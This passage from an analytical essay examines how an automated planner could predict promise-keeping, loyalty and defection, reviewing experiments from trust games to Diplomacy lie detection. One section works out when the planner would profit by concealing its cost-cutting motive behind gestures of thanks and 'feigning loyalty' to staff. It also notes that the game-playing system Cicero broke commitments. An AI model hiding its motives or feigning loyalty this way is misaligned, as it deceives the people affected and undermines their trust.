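| B promised and thinks A believes it (τ = 0.8) | 9.2, so B rolls | 9, so B rolls |
| B promised but thinks A doubts it (τ = 0.5) | 11, so B takes the money | 9, so B rolls |
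| Someone else promised, and B thinks A believes it (τ = 0.8) | 9.2, so B rolls | 14, so B takes the money |

An ordinary promise can't distinguish the two models, because B has given their word and has also raised A's expectations.

### What the promise experiments found

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game with students in California. Without messages, 20 of 45 B players (44 percent) rolled, though none would have if they cared only about their own payoff. When B could first send A a written message, 28 of 42 (67 percent) rolled. Messages from A to B didn't raise the share. In a second version, staying out paid each player $7, and B's messages raised the share from 25 to 49 percent. Across both versions, 79 percent of the B players who made a promise rolled, compared with 33 percent of those who could have made one but didn't.

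*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure. The procedure was designed to remove students' concern with looking good to the experimenters, which might have led to the same behavior.

The players' beliefs also fitted the guilt model. In the first version with messages from B, B players who rolled guessed on average that A players put the chance of a roll at 73 percent, while those who took the money guessed 45 percent. Charness and Dufwenberg added that guilt explains why people don't mind bluffing at poker, where nobody expects honesty. However, B players' beliefs could be a result of their decision, since someone who already intends to roll may assume that others expect it.

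Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching partners. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs before learning which of them would choose between rolling and taking the money. The payoffs were the same as before, but in euros, and the other player could not stay out. After the chat, half of the choosers got a new partner. These choosers knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know whether a switch had happened. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations either way.

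Among choosers who had made a promise, those who kept the same partner rolled 73 percent of the time, while those given a new partner who had received someone else's promise rolled 54 percent of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about what their partners expected, which averaged 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the new partner had received no promise, the average belief fell to 0.62, but 52 percent of choosers still rolled. In this experiment, other people's promises changed what choosers thought their partners expected but did not noticeably change whether they rolled.

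This favours the broken-word model, and it fits Darwall's view that an obligation is owed to someone in particular. If another company buys the warehouse, the packaging firm's owner may know that the new managers expect delivery at the agreed price, but she gave her word to the old ones. A planner that uses the guilt model would predict that she feels just as bound as before. If she is like Vanberg's students, she will feel less bound, although her contract may still bind her legally.

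Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, replied that Vanberg had tested expectations only where the chooser had made no promise to the person concerned. Expectations might matter more when they come from the chooser's own promise. In their experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles, one player could send a message, and the other then decided whether to stay in the game. Both then learned whether a random device gave the first player a 5/6 or a 1/6 chance of being able to pay anything. The device changed what the second player could reasonably expect without changing what the first had promised. The first player chose how much to give in each case if payment turned out to be possible.

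Players who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. Without a promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore proposed that people feel guilt about disappointing expectations only if they have made a promise. One version of their formula is

$$U(a) = 14 - 4a - m\,\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\max\{E - 12a,\ 0\}\right)^2$$

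Here *a* is the share of the full $12 that the player gives, *E* is how many dollars the player thinks the other expects, and *m* is again 1 after a promise and 0 otherwise. Guilt now grows with the square of the shortfall. Giving another dollar costs the player about 33 cents, so someone with γ = 1/6 who could choose any amount would give $2 less than the other expects.

The experiment shows that expectations matter, but apparently not very much. After a promise, players thought their partners expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. That is a drop of $5.90, but gifts fell by only 60 cents. Each player also answered for both devices, which may have encouraged some to give different answers.

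In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues tested both explanations at once. They repeated Vanberg's experiment with 192 students in Rome but told them in advance whether the chance of a switch was 25 or 75 percent. Choosers who had made a promise and kept their partner thought the partner expected more when a switch was unlikely (0.80) than when it was likely (0.65). But they rolled 51 percent of the time when a switch was unlikely and 58 percent when it was likely, so higher expectations didn't make them keep more promises.

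The results only partly supported the broken-word model. When a switch was likely, choosers kept their own promises 58 percent of the time, and rolled 28 percent of the time for a new partner who had a promise from someone else. When a switch was unlikely, the figures were 51 and 47 percent, which did not differ significantly. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, also found that people feel bound to keep promises whatever the other person expects, but identified other motives too. These findings suggest that giving your word has its own effect, and that expectations have a smaller and less reliable one. The size of both effects varies between groups, so a planner couldn't assume that a value of *c* estimated in Jena would hold in Rome.

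### The day-care fine

The promise experiments kept the obligation in place and changed other things. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) suggests that an incentive can weaken the obligation itself. This field study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they abolished it.

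The fine seemed to make parents arrive late more often. The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and almost 19 in the four weeks after they abolished it. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9 to 8 over the same periods.

According to the popular explanation, parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve obligation. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this after the centre removed the fine.

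An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. A parent comes late whenever the extra time is worth more than lateness costs. Suppose that the obligation to be punctual is worth 20 shekels to the parent. Or suppose instead that the parent feels no obligation, but thinks each late arrival carries a 2 percent chance of an expulsion that would cost 1,000 shekels, which also comes to 20. The cost of being late, in shekels, is then:

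| Model of the parent | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the fine | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Also feels a fixed obligation | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Feels an obligation until the fine replaces it | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Fears expulsion until the fine removes the fear | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The first two models predict less lateness during the fine, but lateness increased. The last two predict the increase and give the same costs throughout. A centre could distinguish them by announcing, without introducing a fine, that no child would lose a place because of lateness. Parents who had feared expulsion would start coming later, while parents who had felt an obligation would have no new reason to.

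Later evidence casts doubt on whether the effect is general. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, recreated the study as a survey in which people recruited online imagined being the parents. Respondents expected to be late less under a fine, and they returned to their original answers once it ended. There was very little sign that fines weakened social motives, and respondents' concerns about the contract did not change in the way Gneezy and Rustichini's theory predicted. However, Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. Respondents were predicting their own actions, and they may have used the same simple theory of incentives that failed in Haifa.

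### What an obligation term can repair

A planner that models only incentives makes two related errors. It predicts that too many people will break promises when they would gain by it, and it treats penalties as simply making misconduct less rewarding. The first error would lose money in the trust game. Suppose the planner is player A and can get $5 by staying out. If a share *r* of B players roll, going in earns 10*r* dollars on average, so it is the better choice only if *r* is above one half. The planner predicts that *r* is zero and always stays out. Without messages, staying out happens to be right, because 44 percent rolled and going in would have earned $4.40 on average. After a promise, 75 percent rolled in that version of the game, so staying out costs the planner an average of $2.50.

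The planner can correct this error by modelling B as averse to breaking promises. This changes the planner's predictions but not its goal. A behaviour-only model could do equally well here by recording that three-quarters of people who promise to roll do so. The planner would still need to learn how much promises matter to each person. When Ederer and Stremitzer fitted their model to 104 players, just under half showed no aversion to guilt, while about a quarter gave enough to avoid guilt completely. The average for such a varied group would be of little help in predicting whether a warehouse's only packaging supplier will keep its word.

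A fixed term would not correct the second error either. In the day-care example, the planner would become even more confident that parents would come on time, because it would add the fine to an obligation that may no longer exist. The $5,000 that an earlier example assigned to the owner's word has the same weakness. If the planner adds a penalty for late delivery, the owner might still feel bound by her word, or she might start to treat the penalty as the price of delivering late.

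To predict whether someone will deliver what she promised, the planner needs a term that depends on whom she promised, whether she has an excuse, and what she thinks the penalty means. A model that covers enough of these conditions to handle a new kind of contract would already contain much of the explanation she would give for delivering.

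## Loyalty: why people stay when leaving pays

The owner of the packaging firm has promised to deliver at one price for a year, so the planner has explicit terms to work from. Loyalty rarely has such terms. The forklift driver who keeps turning down better-paid jobs never promised to stay, and she may not know how good an offer would have to be, or how badly the warehouse would have to treat her, for her to leave.

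### Habit, self-interest and belief in a cause

The American philosopher Josiah Royce, who built an ethical theory around loyalty in 1908, defined it as a person's willing, practical and thoroughgoing devotion to a cause. John Kleinig, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty, thinks we are mainly loyal to people and groups. The two views are similar, because Royce's causes involve devotion to a community. For Kleinig, loyal people usually identify with the object of their loyalty. They are loyal to *their* friends and *their* country, whose actions make them feel proud or ashamed.

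A customer with a café's loyalty card may have no such tie. She comes back because every tenth coffee is free, and if the café across the road gives away every eighth, she goes there. She fails the legal scholar George Fletcher's test of loyalty, which is whether someone would refuse to follow if a competitor beckoned. Another customer might pass the test only because this café is on his way to work, and stop coming when his office moves. Kleinig also notes that we may join an association for what we get out of it and only later come to value it for its own sake. A customer who came for the free coffee can therefore become loyal without buying any more coffee, and the café will find out only if it ends the scheme.

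A soldier's loyalty is harder to tell from belief in the cause while his army is winning, because both motives keep him at his post. Once defeat is certain, a soldier who cares only about the cause has little reason to risk his life, since his death would no longer help it. But one who is loyal to the men in his company may stay because they are staying, even if he has doubted the cause for years.

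The forklift driver's refusals also don't show whom she is loyal to. If her foreman takes a job at the warehouse across the road, she has a reason to follow him if she is loyal to him, but a reason to stay if she is loyal to the firm. A planner that has recorded only that she is "loyal" can't predict whether she will follow him.

Philosophers also disagree about how loyalty ends. Ashley Purdy argued in 2025 that loyalty is insensitive to judgement. On this view, a loyal person acts as soon as she sees that something would help a friend, and may refuse to reconsider even if she sees that acting goes against good judgement. Simon Keller makes a related claim about unchosen loyalties such as patriotism, which he thinks leads people to discount criticism of their country. Kleinig replies to Purdy that loyalty normally rests on a judgement that the other party is trustworthy, so a serious failure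 by that party can forfeit it. The breaking point varies from person to person. For example, one woman may see her husband's infidelity as damage to repair, while another sees it as the end of the marriage.

A planner considering a harsh measure needs to estimate the point at which loyal people would leave, and complaints, the most visible warning, may mislead it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an institution declines, loyal members stay for a time and complain, hoping to put it right, instead of leaving at once. A planner that has learned from ordinary suppliers that complaints usually precede a departure might therefore mistake its most loyal supplier for the one most likely to leave.

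### Offers that make refusal angrier

If loyalty were worth a fixed amount to a person, more money could never make them less willing to give it up. They would accept a deal if its benefits *b* plus a payment *m* exceeded the value *s* of what they had to abandon. Raising *m* would bring them closer to accepting if *s* were finite and have no effect if *s* were infinite. It could make them less willing only if the offer itself raised *s* or made the deal worse in some other way.

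Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) reported such harm in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They ran experiments within surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they ruled out the compromises however great the benefit to their people. This group made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

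Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version created a Palestinian state and required Israel to give up 99 percent of the West Bank. In the second version, the United States also paid a billion dollars a year for a century. In the third, there was no payment, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

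As an economist would expect, the money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but it increased both among absolutists. A symbolic concession by the other side made absolutists less hostile, even though it did not seem to make them more confident that the deal would bring peace or a Palestinian state. Among absolutist students, the concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by 48 percent. If 40 percent of a group would otherwise have reacted that way, about 26 percent would do so after the concession. Among settlers, a concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by 75 percent.

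Participants were randomly assigned to the deals, so the added money probably caused the extra anger. They were not randomly assigned to be absolutists, though, so some other difference between the two groups might explain why they reacted in opposite ways. The source of the money may also have mattered, because in both of the students' experiments it came from Israel and may have looked like a bribe from an enemy. Ginges and colleagues suggest that penalties for refusing can backfire too, but they tested only offers. Their evidence on penalties was an anecdote from a former Israeli general, who observed that Hamas still refused to recognise Israel under a boycott that left its government's workers unpaid.

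On a rival view, such values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people call them priceless but find ways to compromise once the stakes are high enough. A survey about imaginary deals can't settle this, since people lose nothing by refusing an imaginary billion dollars.

Even so, a planner could use the result without knowing what it is like to hold anything sacred. Answers to one survey question, about whether any benefit could justify the compromise, predicted whether money would help or hurt. Designing the symbolic concession takes more knowledge, because somebody has to work out which words or claims the other side would find painful to give up. A planner that judged an apology by its material effects would give it almost no value.

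### The will to fight

In September 2014, President Obama agreed with his director of national intelligence that the United States had underestimated the Islamic State and overestimated the Iraqi army. The director called the will to fight "an imponderable". Gómez, López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) tried to measure it in *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict*. They interviewed 56 men who had fought the Islamic State at the Iraqi village of Kudilah: 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. About ninety Islamic State fighters faced several hundred opponents there, and more than half of the ninety died.

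The researchers asked each man which of five things he would do for his most sacred values, such as an independent Kurdistan: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. He scored one point for each that he would accept. The Peshmerga averaged 2.56 points, the army Kurds 1.82 and the militiamen 1.70.

In the interviews, the men also had to choose between their sacred values and the groups to which they felt inseparably bound. Fifty-nine percent chose at least one value over their family, and these men scored higher on the sacrifice scale. In a comparable online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77 percent of those who had to choose between a value and their family chose the family.

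Finally, the men compared their own group with the Islamic State in physical strength, which they understood as manpower and firepower, and in spiritual strength, which they understood as inner conviction. The further they rated their own group above the enemy in spiritual strength, the more sacrifices they said they would make (β = 0.40, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the first went with a rise of 0.40 standard deviations in the second). The difference in physical strength did not reliably predict their answers about sacrifice. Together the two comparisons accounted for 19 percent of the variation between fighters in those answers.

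That is respectable for two questions, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. With so few men, the weak result for physical strength doesn't show that weapons and numbers have no effect. The scale is also an odd measure of the will to fight, since four of its five points are for killing or torturing people or letting the family suffer. A man who would die at his post but never harm a civilian could score very low.

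Most importantly, the scale records what men said they would do. Gómez and colleagues respond that more than half of the men had been wounded in battle, and that the wounded men expressed more willingness than the others. But being wounded depends partly on luck, and a wound may itself make a man more willing. To predict which units will hold, a planner would need men's answers from before a battle and a record of who then ran away.

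It is also unclear whether the cause or the group matters more. In an earlier study, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues found that a feeling of oneness with close comrades was a main reason Libyan insurgents fought. Gómez and colleagues object that Whitehouse's team never asked about values. The two explanations lead to different predictions if, say, a commander breaks up a unit and sends its men to fight for the same cause among strangers.

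### Predicting desertion from army records

Costa and Kahn (2001), in *Cowards and Heroes*, used the records of 31,854 white enlisted men in 303 Union Army infantry companies to study desertion during the American Civil War. They argue that a purely self-interested soldier would have deserted. More than one in five of the white men who took part in the war died, over half of them from disease. The army got back only about 80,000 of roughly 200,000 deserters, and it executed 147. Yet over 90 percent of Union soldiers never deserted, and half of those whose three-year terms ran out signed up again.

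A planner that considered only pay and punishment would therefore have expected the army to melt away. Costa and Kahn did much better without asking any soldier for his reasons. They used facts that a clerk could have copied from a file, including each man's age, occupation, birthplace and year of enlistment, the votes for Lincoln in his county, the death rate in his company and the Union's recent victories. They also measured how mixed his company was. For occupations, the measure is

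$$f = 1 - \sum_k s_k^2$$

where *s*ₖ is the share of the company's men in occupation *k*. It equals the chance that two random picks from the company have different occupations. A company consisting only of farmers scores 0, and one with equal numbers of farmers and artisans scores 0.5.

Men in mixed companies deserted more. Moving from 0 to 1 on the occupational measure multiplied the rate of desertion at any given time by about 3.4. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from roughly 1.3 to 9. Labourers deserted at nearly 1.6 times the rate of farmers, and men who joined in 1863 at 2.3 times the rate of those who joined in 1861. Volunteers deserted about a quarter less than draftees and paid substitutes.

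Costa and Kahn also used their model to compare these influences. The average predicted probability of desertion was 9.4 percent. It fell to 5.4 percent assuming every man was an 1861 volunteer from the most pro-Lincoln county, and to 6.0 percent assuming no one in the company died and the Union won every battle. It fell to 1.6 percent assuming all the men in each company had the same birthplace, occupation and age.

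The last figure overstates how much company make-up mattered in practice. A company whose men were all the same age would be almost nine standard deviations below average on the age measure, so the model was extrapolating far beyond any real company. A more realistic comparison is with a company one standard deviation less mixed than average in all three respects. By Costa and Kahn's estimates, its men would desert at a rate about a third lower, between 6 and 7 percent instead of 9.4 percent.

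An improvement of that size helps a general decide which companies to trust to guard a bridge, but it is much less useful for predicting what any one soldier will do. A prediction that every man would stay would be right for about nine men in ten but miss every deserter. Costa and Kahn were looking for causes rather than building a forecasting tool, and they did not report how often their model could identify deserters in companies that were not used to fit it.

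Their results do refute the claim that nobody can predict loyalty at all without access to people's reasons. But they also show how such predictions can fail. None of the company measures predicted which men would re-enlist when their terms ended, although re-enlisting looks like another test of the same loyalty. A cash bounty did predict it. (Money evidently doesn't offend every loyal person, and a soldier who wrote home that three years was long enough for one man saw no dishonour in leaving.)

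More seriously, similarity among the men may have had the opposite effect elsewhere. Costa and Kahn cite a 1991 study by the sociologist Peter Bearman, who argued that local homogeneity led to high desertion rates among North Carolina's soldiers. Men from the same place were probably loyal to it, and in some circumstances that loyalty drew them home together. Even within the Union Army, soldiers in general were more likely to desert if their company was at least half Irish, although Irish soldiers were less likely to.

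A planner that had learned from Union records that similar men stay together could therefore have made its worst mistakes in North Carolina. It could have learned the exception from North Carolina's records, but only after the desertions. To predict it, the planner would have needed to know what the men were loyal to. Costa and Kahn themselves chose to measure similarity because they thought soldiers risk their lives out of concern for their comrades and a desire for their respect.

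### When the planner's own action changes the answer

A planner's predictions guide how it treats people, and that treatment may change how they behave, whereas Costa and Kahn's analysis had no effect on whether soldiers deserted. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) demonstrated the effect of treatment on behavior with a simple experiment. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

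Agents gave about 25 points on average when the principal left them free and about 12 when the principal imposed a minimum of 5. When the minimum was 10, they averaged 23 if left free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it. A minimum of 20 guaranteed enough to make up for the loss of goodwill. A principal who thought agents cared only about points would always have imposed the minimum, expecting a free agent to give nothing. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. When the experimenters set a minimum of 10, so that it no longer expressed the principal's distrust, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it.

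The effect seems to be real but smaller than this. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Many agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but principals usually lost no more from this than they gained from the minimum. In a further experiment, everyone received a flat fee, so no choice cost them money, and there the losses did exceed the gains. People may therefore show more resentment when it costs them nothing, which is a reason for caution about the hypothetical peace deals too.

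If a planner learns only from its own records, even a modest effect can keep it on a worse policy. For example, a planner in the role of Falk and Kosfeld's principal might always impose the minimum of 5. Its records would show an average gift of 12, with many agents giving the bare minimum. It would conclude that people are ungenerous and would give even less without a minimum. Each new round would seem to confirm this, because the planner would never see the average of 25 points that agents give when no minimum is imposed. Its predictions would be accurate for the only policy it uses, but it would receive about half of what it could have.

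A planner can learn whether trust works by sometimes leaving people free and comparing the results. This carries little risk in a game with strangers, but more with a loyal workforce, because people remember how the planner treated them. Staff who have worked under surveillance for a year may not regain their goodwill in the week when the cameras are off, and the planner might wrongly conclude that trust doesn't work.

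### Motives that people can see

A defender of the planner could reply that people's reactions are one more thing to predict. P(o | a) is already the probability of an outcome *given the planner's action*, so it should account for resentment of an imposed minimum as much as for lateness or illness. Such a calculation could accommodate all of Falk and Kosfeld's results. Most of their principals chose not to impose the two lower minimums, which suggests that ordinary people make this calculation easily.

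The reply is harder to apply if people respond to the motive behind an action as well as to the action, because the planner then has to predict what its staff believe about the planner itself. Suppose two managers give the same day off after the Christmas rush, one out of gratitude and the other because a program has calculated that it will reduce resignations. They can get different results once the staff know why. If the planner's records come from the first manager's time, they will overstate how well the same gesture will work once everybody knows that a system with a profit goal makes the decisions.

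The planner could try to conceal its motive, and we can work out when this pays. Let a day off cost 2, in thousands of dollars, and bring in extra work worth 10 if the staff take it as thanks, a net gain of 8. Let there be a 10 percent chance that they discover the calculation behind it, which leads to a total loss of *L* as people stop doing favours or start accepting outside offers. The gesture is worthwhile only if

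$$0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L < 72$$

A workforce that has been turning down higher wages for years could easily be worth more than that. The risk also grows with each gesture. If each one has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the staff are more likely than not to have found out by the seventh. And a company may have no secret to keep, since everyone who works with its purchasing system probably knows it exists to cut costs.

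The reply still holds as a claim about prediction. A planner with a good model of its staff can foresee that they will see through the gesture, and decide not to make it. The interactive models described earlier, which represent other people's beliefs about the planner, were built for this kind of problem. A behaviour-only model would have to find an observable stand-in for those beliefs, such as whether the staff have read about the system in the news.

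Perceived motives do limit how much loyalty the planner can obtain. Kleinig observes that loyal members of a group often expect loyalty in return. A planner that values its staff only for their effects can predict this expectation perfectly but cannot meet it. It can feign loyalty, at the risk just calculated, or give up on loyalty and pay the market wage. Its owners can also remove some decisions from its control, for example by guaranteeing every driver a job for five years whatever the planner calculates. The drivers could then rely on the guarantee without trusting the planner, much as Falk and Kosfeld's agents did not hold a minimum against a principal who had not chosen it.

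## Defection: what makes it predictable

People who intend to break a promise, unlike those who intend to keep it, usually have a reason to hide their intention, because a partner who knows in advance can find somebody else or strike first. To foresee defection, a planner therefore has to predict people who may be trying to mislead it.

### The prisoner's dilemma, open exit and mistakes

Experimenters usually run the prisoner's dilemma with money instead of prison sentences. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used these dollar payoffs in an experiment published in 1993. Your own payoff is listed first.

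| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the prison sentences, defecting always pays a player more, but both do better if neither defects. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, give the general conditions. Let *T* be the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection and *S* the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

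$$T > R > P > S \quad\text{and}\quad 2R > T + S$$

The second condition means that two players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other.

A planner whose only goal was to maximize its own dollars would defect in a single game of this kind whatever it expected its partner to do, so predicting the partner's choice would not help it. Predictions become useful when a planner can choose its partners, take precautions or play again, and the warehouse planner can do all three.

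Defecting from an alliance differs from leaving it openly. A supplier who gives six months' notice leaves openly, and the warehouse has time to replace her. She defects if she promises on Monday to deliver on Friday, having already sold the packaging to a rival. If her lorry breaks down on the way, she has done neither, although the warehouse may record the same missed delivery. Repeated defection in experiments can also have different causes, since the person may be selfish, expect their partner to defect, or not realise that cooperation would benefit them. *Facing the Grim Truth* rules out some of these explanations by having people play against robots, so it can separate strategic mistakes from "sniping", which is deliberate defection late in the game.

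### What a conversation reveals

Frank, Gilovich and Regan put strangers in groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The players knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, and they could make any promises they liked. After talking, each player predicted what the other two would do. About a quarter of all choices were defections, but when a player predicted that a partner would defect, the partner did so more than half the time.

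Sparks and colleagues combined this result with five later experiments, including three of their own. Players talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four. Overall, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high for partners who later cooperated as for those who defected (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6).

Suppose players wrongly suspect 20 percent of cooperators. An odds ratio of 2.2 then means they suspect about 35 percent of defectors. If 30 percent of people defect, a partner they suspect has about a 43 percent chance of defecting. That is better than guessing, but more than half of the people they suspect would cooperate.

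The results also varied a good deal. In one experiment by Sparks and colleagues, the one with the largest groups, players did no better than chance. The analysis left out players who openly said they would defect; their partners always believed them.

People may need to know beforehand that they will be predicting defection. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices and guessed one another's choices no better than chance. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face, which an earlier study had linked to defection, did not predict it here.

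Some easily recorded facts did predict the students' choices. Students from wealthier neighbourhoods cooperated more, and students generally tended to cooperate more with attractive partners. Those with more psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with people who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. A planner with such records might have predicted cooperation better than the students in the room did, but Manson and colleagues found these patterns in a single small sample.

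Other experiments suggest that modest skill at prediction gives little protection against defection. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, players more often rejected people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that players predicted one another better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to.

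### Whether expecting betrayal brings it about

If many people cooperate only when they expect cooperation, a planner that predicts defection may provoke it. In a 1970 study, the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski asked players before a repeated prisoner's dilemma whether they meant to cooperate or compete. Cooperative players who met a competitive partner soon began to defect themselves. The competitive players then judged these partners to be competitive by nature, overlooking their own part in the change. Kelley and Stahelski concluded that competitive people come to believe nearly everyone is competitive, while cooperative people expect others to vary because they see both kinds of behaviour.

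A planner can fall into the same trap without feeling suspicion. Suppose it plays ten rounds, with the payoffs above, against a tit-for-tat player, who cooperates in the first round and then copies the planner's previous move. If the planner predicts defection and always defects, it earns $3 in the first round and $1 in each of the next nine, or $12 in total. Cooperating throughout would have earned it $20. Yet its records show that the partner defected in nine of the ten rounds.

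Like the principal who always imposes a minimum gift, this planner never observes the results of its other policy. Cooperating once would cost it $1, and its tit-for-tat partner would then cooperate in the next round. A real supplier may take much longer to cooperate again.

Precautions that a partner can see are especially risky. If the planner suspects its packaging supplier will defect and asks a rival supplier for a quote, the first supplier's owner may hear of it and accept another customer's order instead. The planner would then record its prediction as correct, even though its own request prompted the defection. Quietly building up its stock of packaging would have protected it with less risk.

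Theories about people's motives may also make people more selfish. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) argued that exposure to the economist's model of self-interested behaviour encourages people to act that way, though people who choose to study economics may be more selfish to begin with. But being good at reading people doesn't have to make anyone suspicious. *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation* (Ridinger and McBride, 2017) found that having players in a prisoner's dilemma move one after the other, rather than together, raised both cooperation and the expectation of cooperation more among people with greater theory-of-mind ability.

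### Diplomacy and the language of betrayal

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out most of what happens before a real betrayal. Researchers have observed more of this lead-up in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. To win alone, a player must control 18 of the 34 supply centres, which are cities and regions on the map. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, then write orders for their armies and fleets. All the orders take effect at once.

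Diplomacy has no dice. The larger force wins and the defender wins ties, so an army usually needs another unit's support to take a defended territory. Players rarely have enough units to do this alone, so they have to ask others for help. The rules don't make anyone keep a promise, and an ally who has moved armies to help you may have left their own cities undefended.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 145,000 messages from 249 online games. It counted two players as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons (each game year has two). A betrayal had to include at least two hostile acts, and moves that allies sometimes make for innocent reasons did not count as hostile. These rules make it less likely that the study mistook a slip for a betrayal.

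The length of a friendship by itself helped predict whether it would end in hostility. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35 percent chance of ending that way, compared with 23 percent for one of ten seasons or more. To test whether language improved the prediction, Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of a game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act.

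Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships and planned ahead less than their victims. Just before the betrayal, they became even more positive but less polite, while their victims made more requests and became more polite. A statistical model using such features could distinguish seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons of lasting ones with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent by chance.

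Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims had failed to see the betrayal coming. This comparison makes the model's result sound better than it is, because a player who foresaw a betrayal and attacked first would appear in the data as the betrayer. The sample's victims are therefore only the players who failed to foresee it.

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues measured players' intentions more directly by asking them. In 12 games, senders marked each message as truthful or a lie before sending it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. About 5 percent of the 17,289 messages were lies. The players included tournament veterans, and whoever told the most successful lies in a game won $10.

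Recipients spotted only 42 of the 207 lies in the games set aside for testing. The best computer model, which used the earlier conversation and how well each player was doing, spotted 38. Only 10 lies were spotted by both, so players who combined their own suspicions with the model's warnings could have caught 70, or about a third. Players were better at catching lies that they could check with someone else, while the model was better at detecting lies that involved vague excuses or promises about the distant future. Words that express sincerity, such as "honest" and "candidly", were more common in lies.

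### What an offer would gain its sender

Liars can change their words more easily than their interests. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates what each player stands to gain from an offer, using estimates from Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system from Meta that sometimes broke its own commitments. Cicero's function *V* estimates a player's future success from the moves that everyone makes.

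The method calculates three quantities. In the brackets below, the recipient's choice comes first (to accept the offer or to decline it and follow another plan), and the sender's comes second (to honour the offer or to betray the recipient):

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= V_{\text{recipient}}(\text{accept}, \text{honour}) - V_{\text{recipient}}(\text{decline}, \text{honour})\\
\text{switch} &= V_{\text{recipient}}(\text{accept}, \text{honour}) - V_{\text{recipient}}(\text{accept}, \text{betray})\\
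\text{edge} &= V_{\text{sender}}(\text{accept}, \text{betray}) - V_{\text{sender}}(\text{decline}, \text{betray})
\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what the recipient gains by going along with the offer if the sender is honest, and the switch is what the recipient loses by going along if the sender is dishonest. The edge is how much better the sender's own plan works if the recipient goes along.

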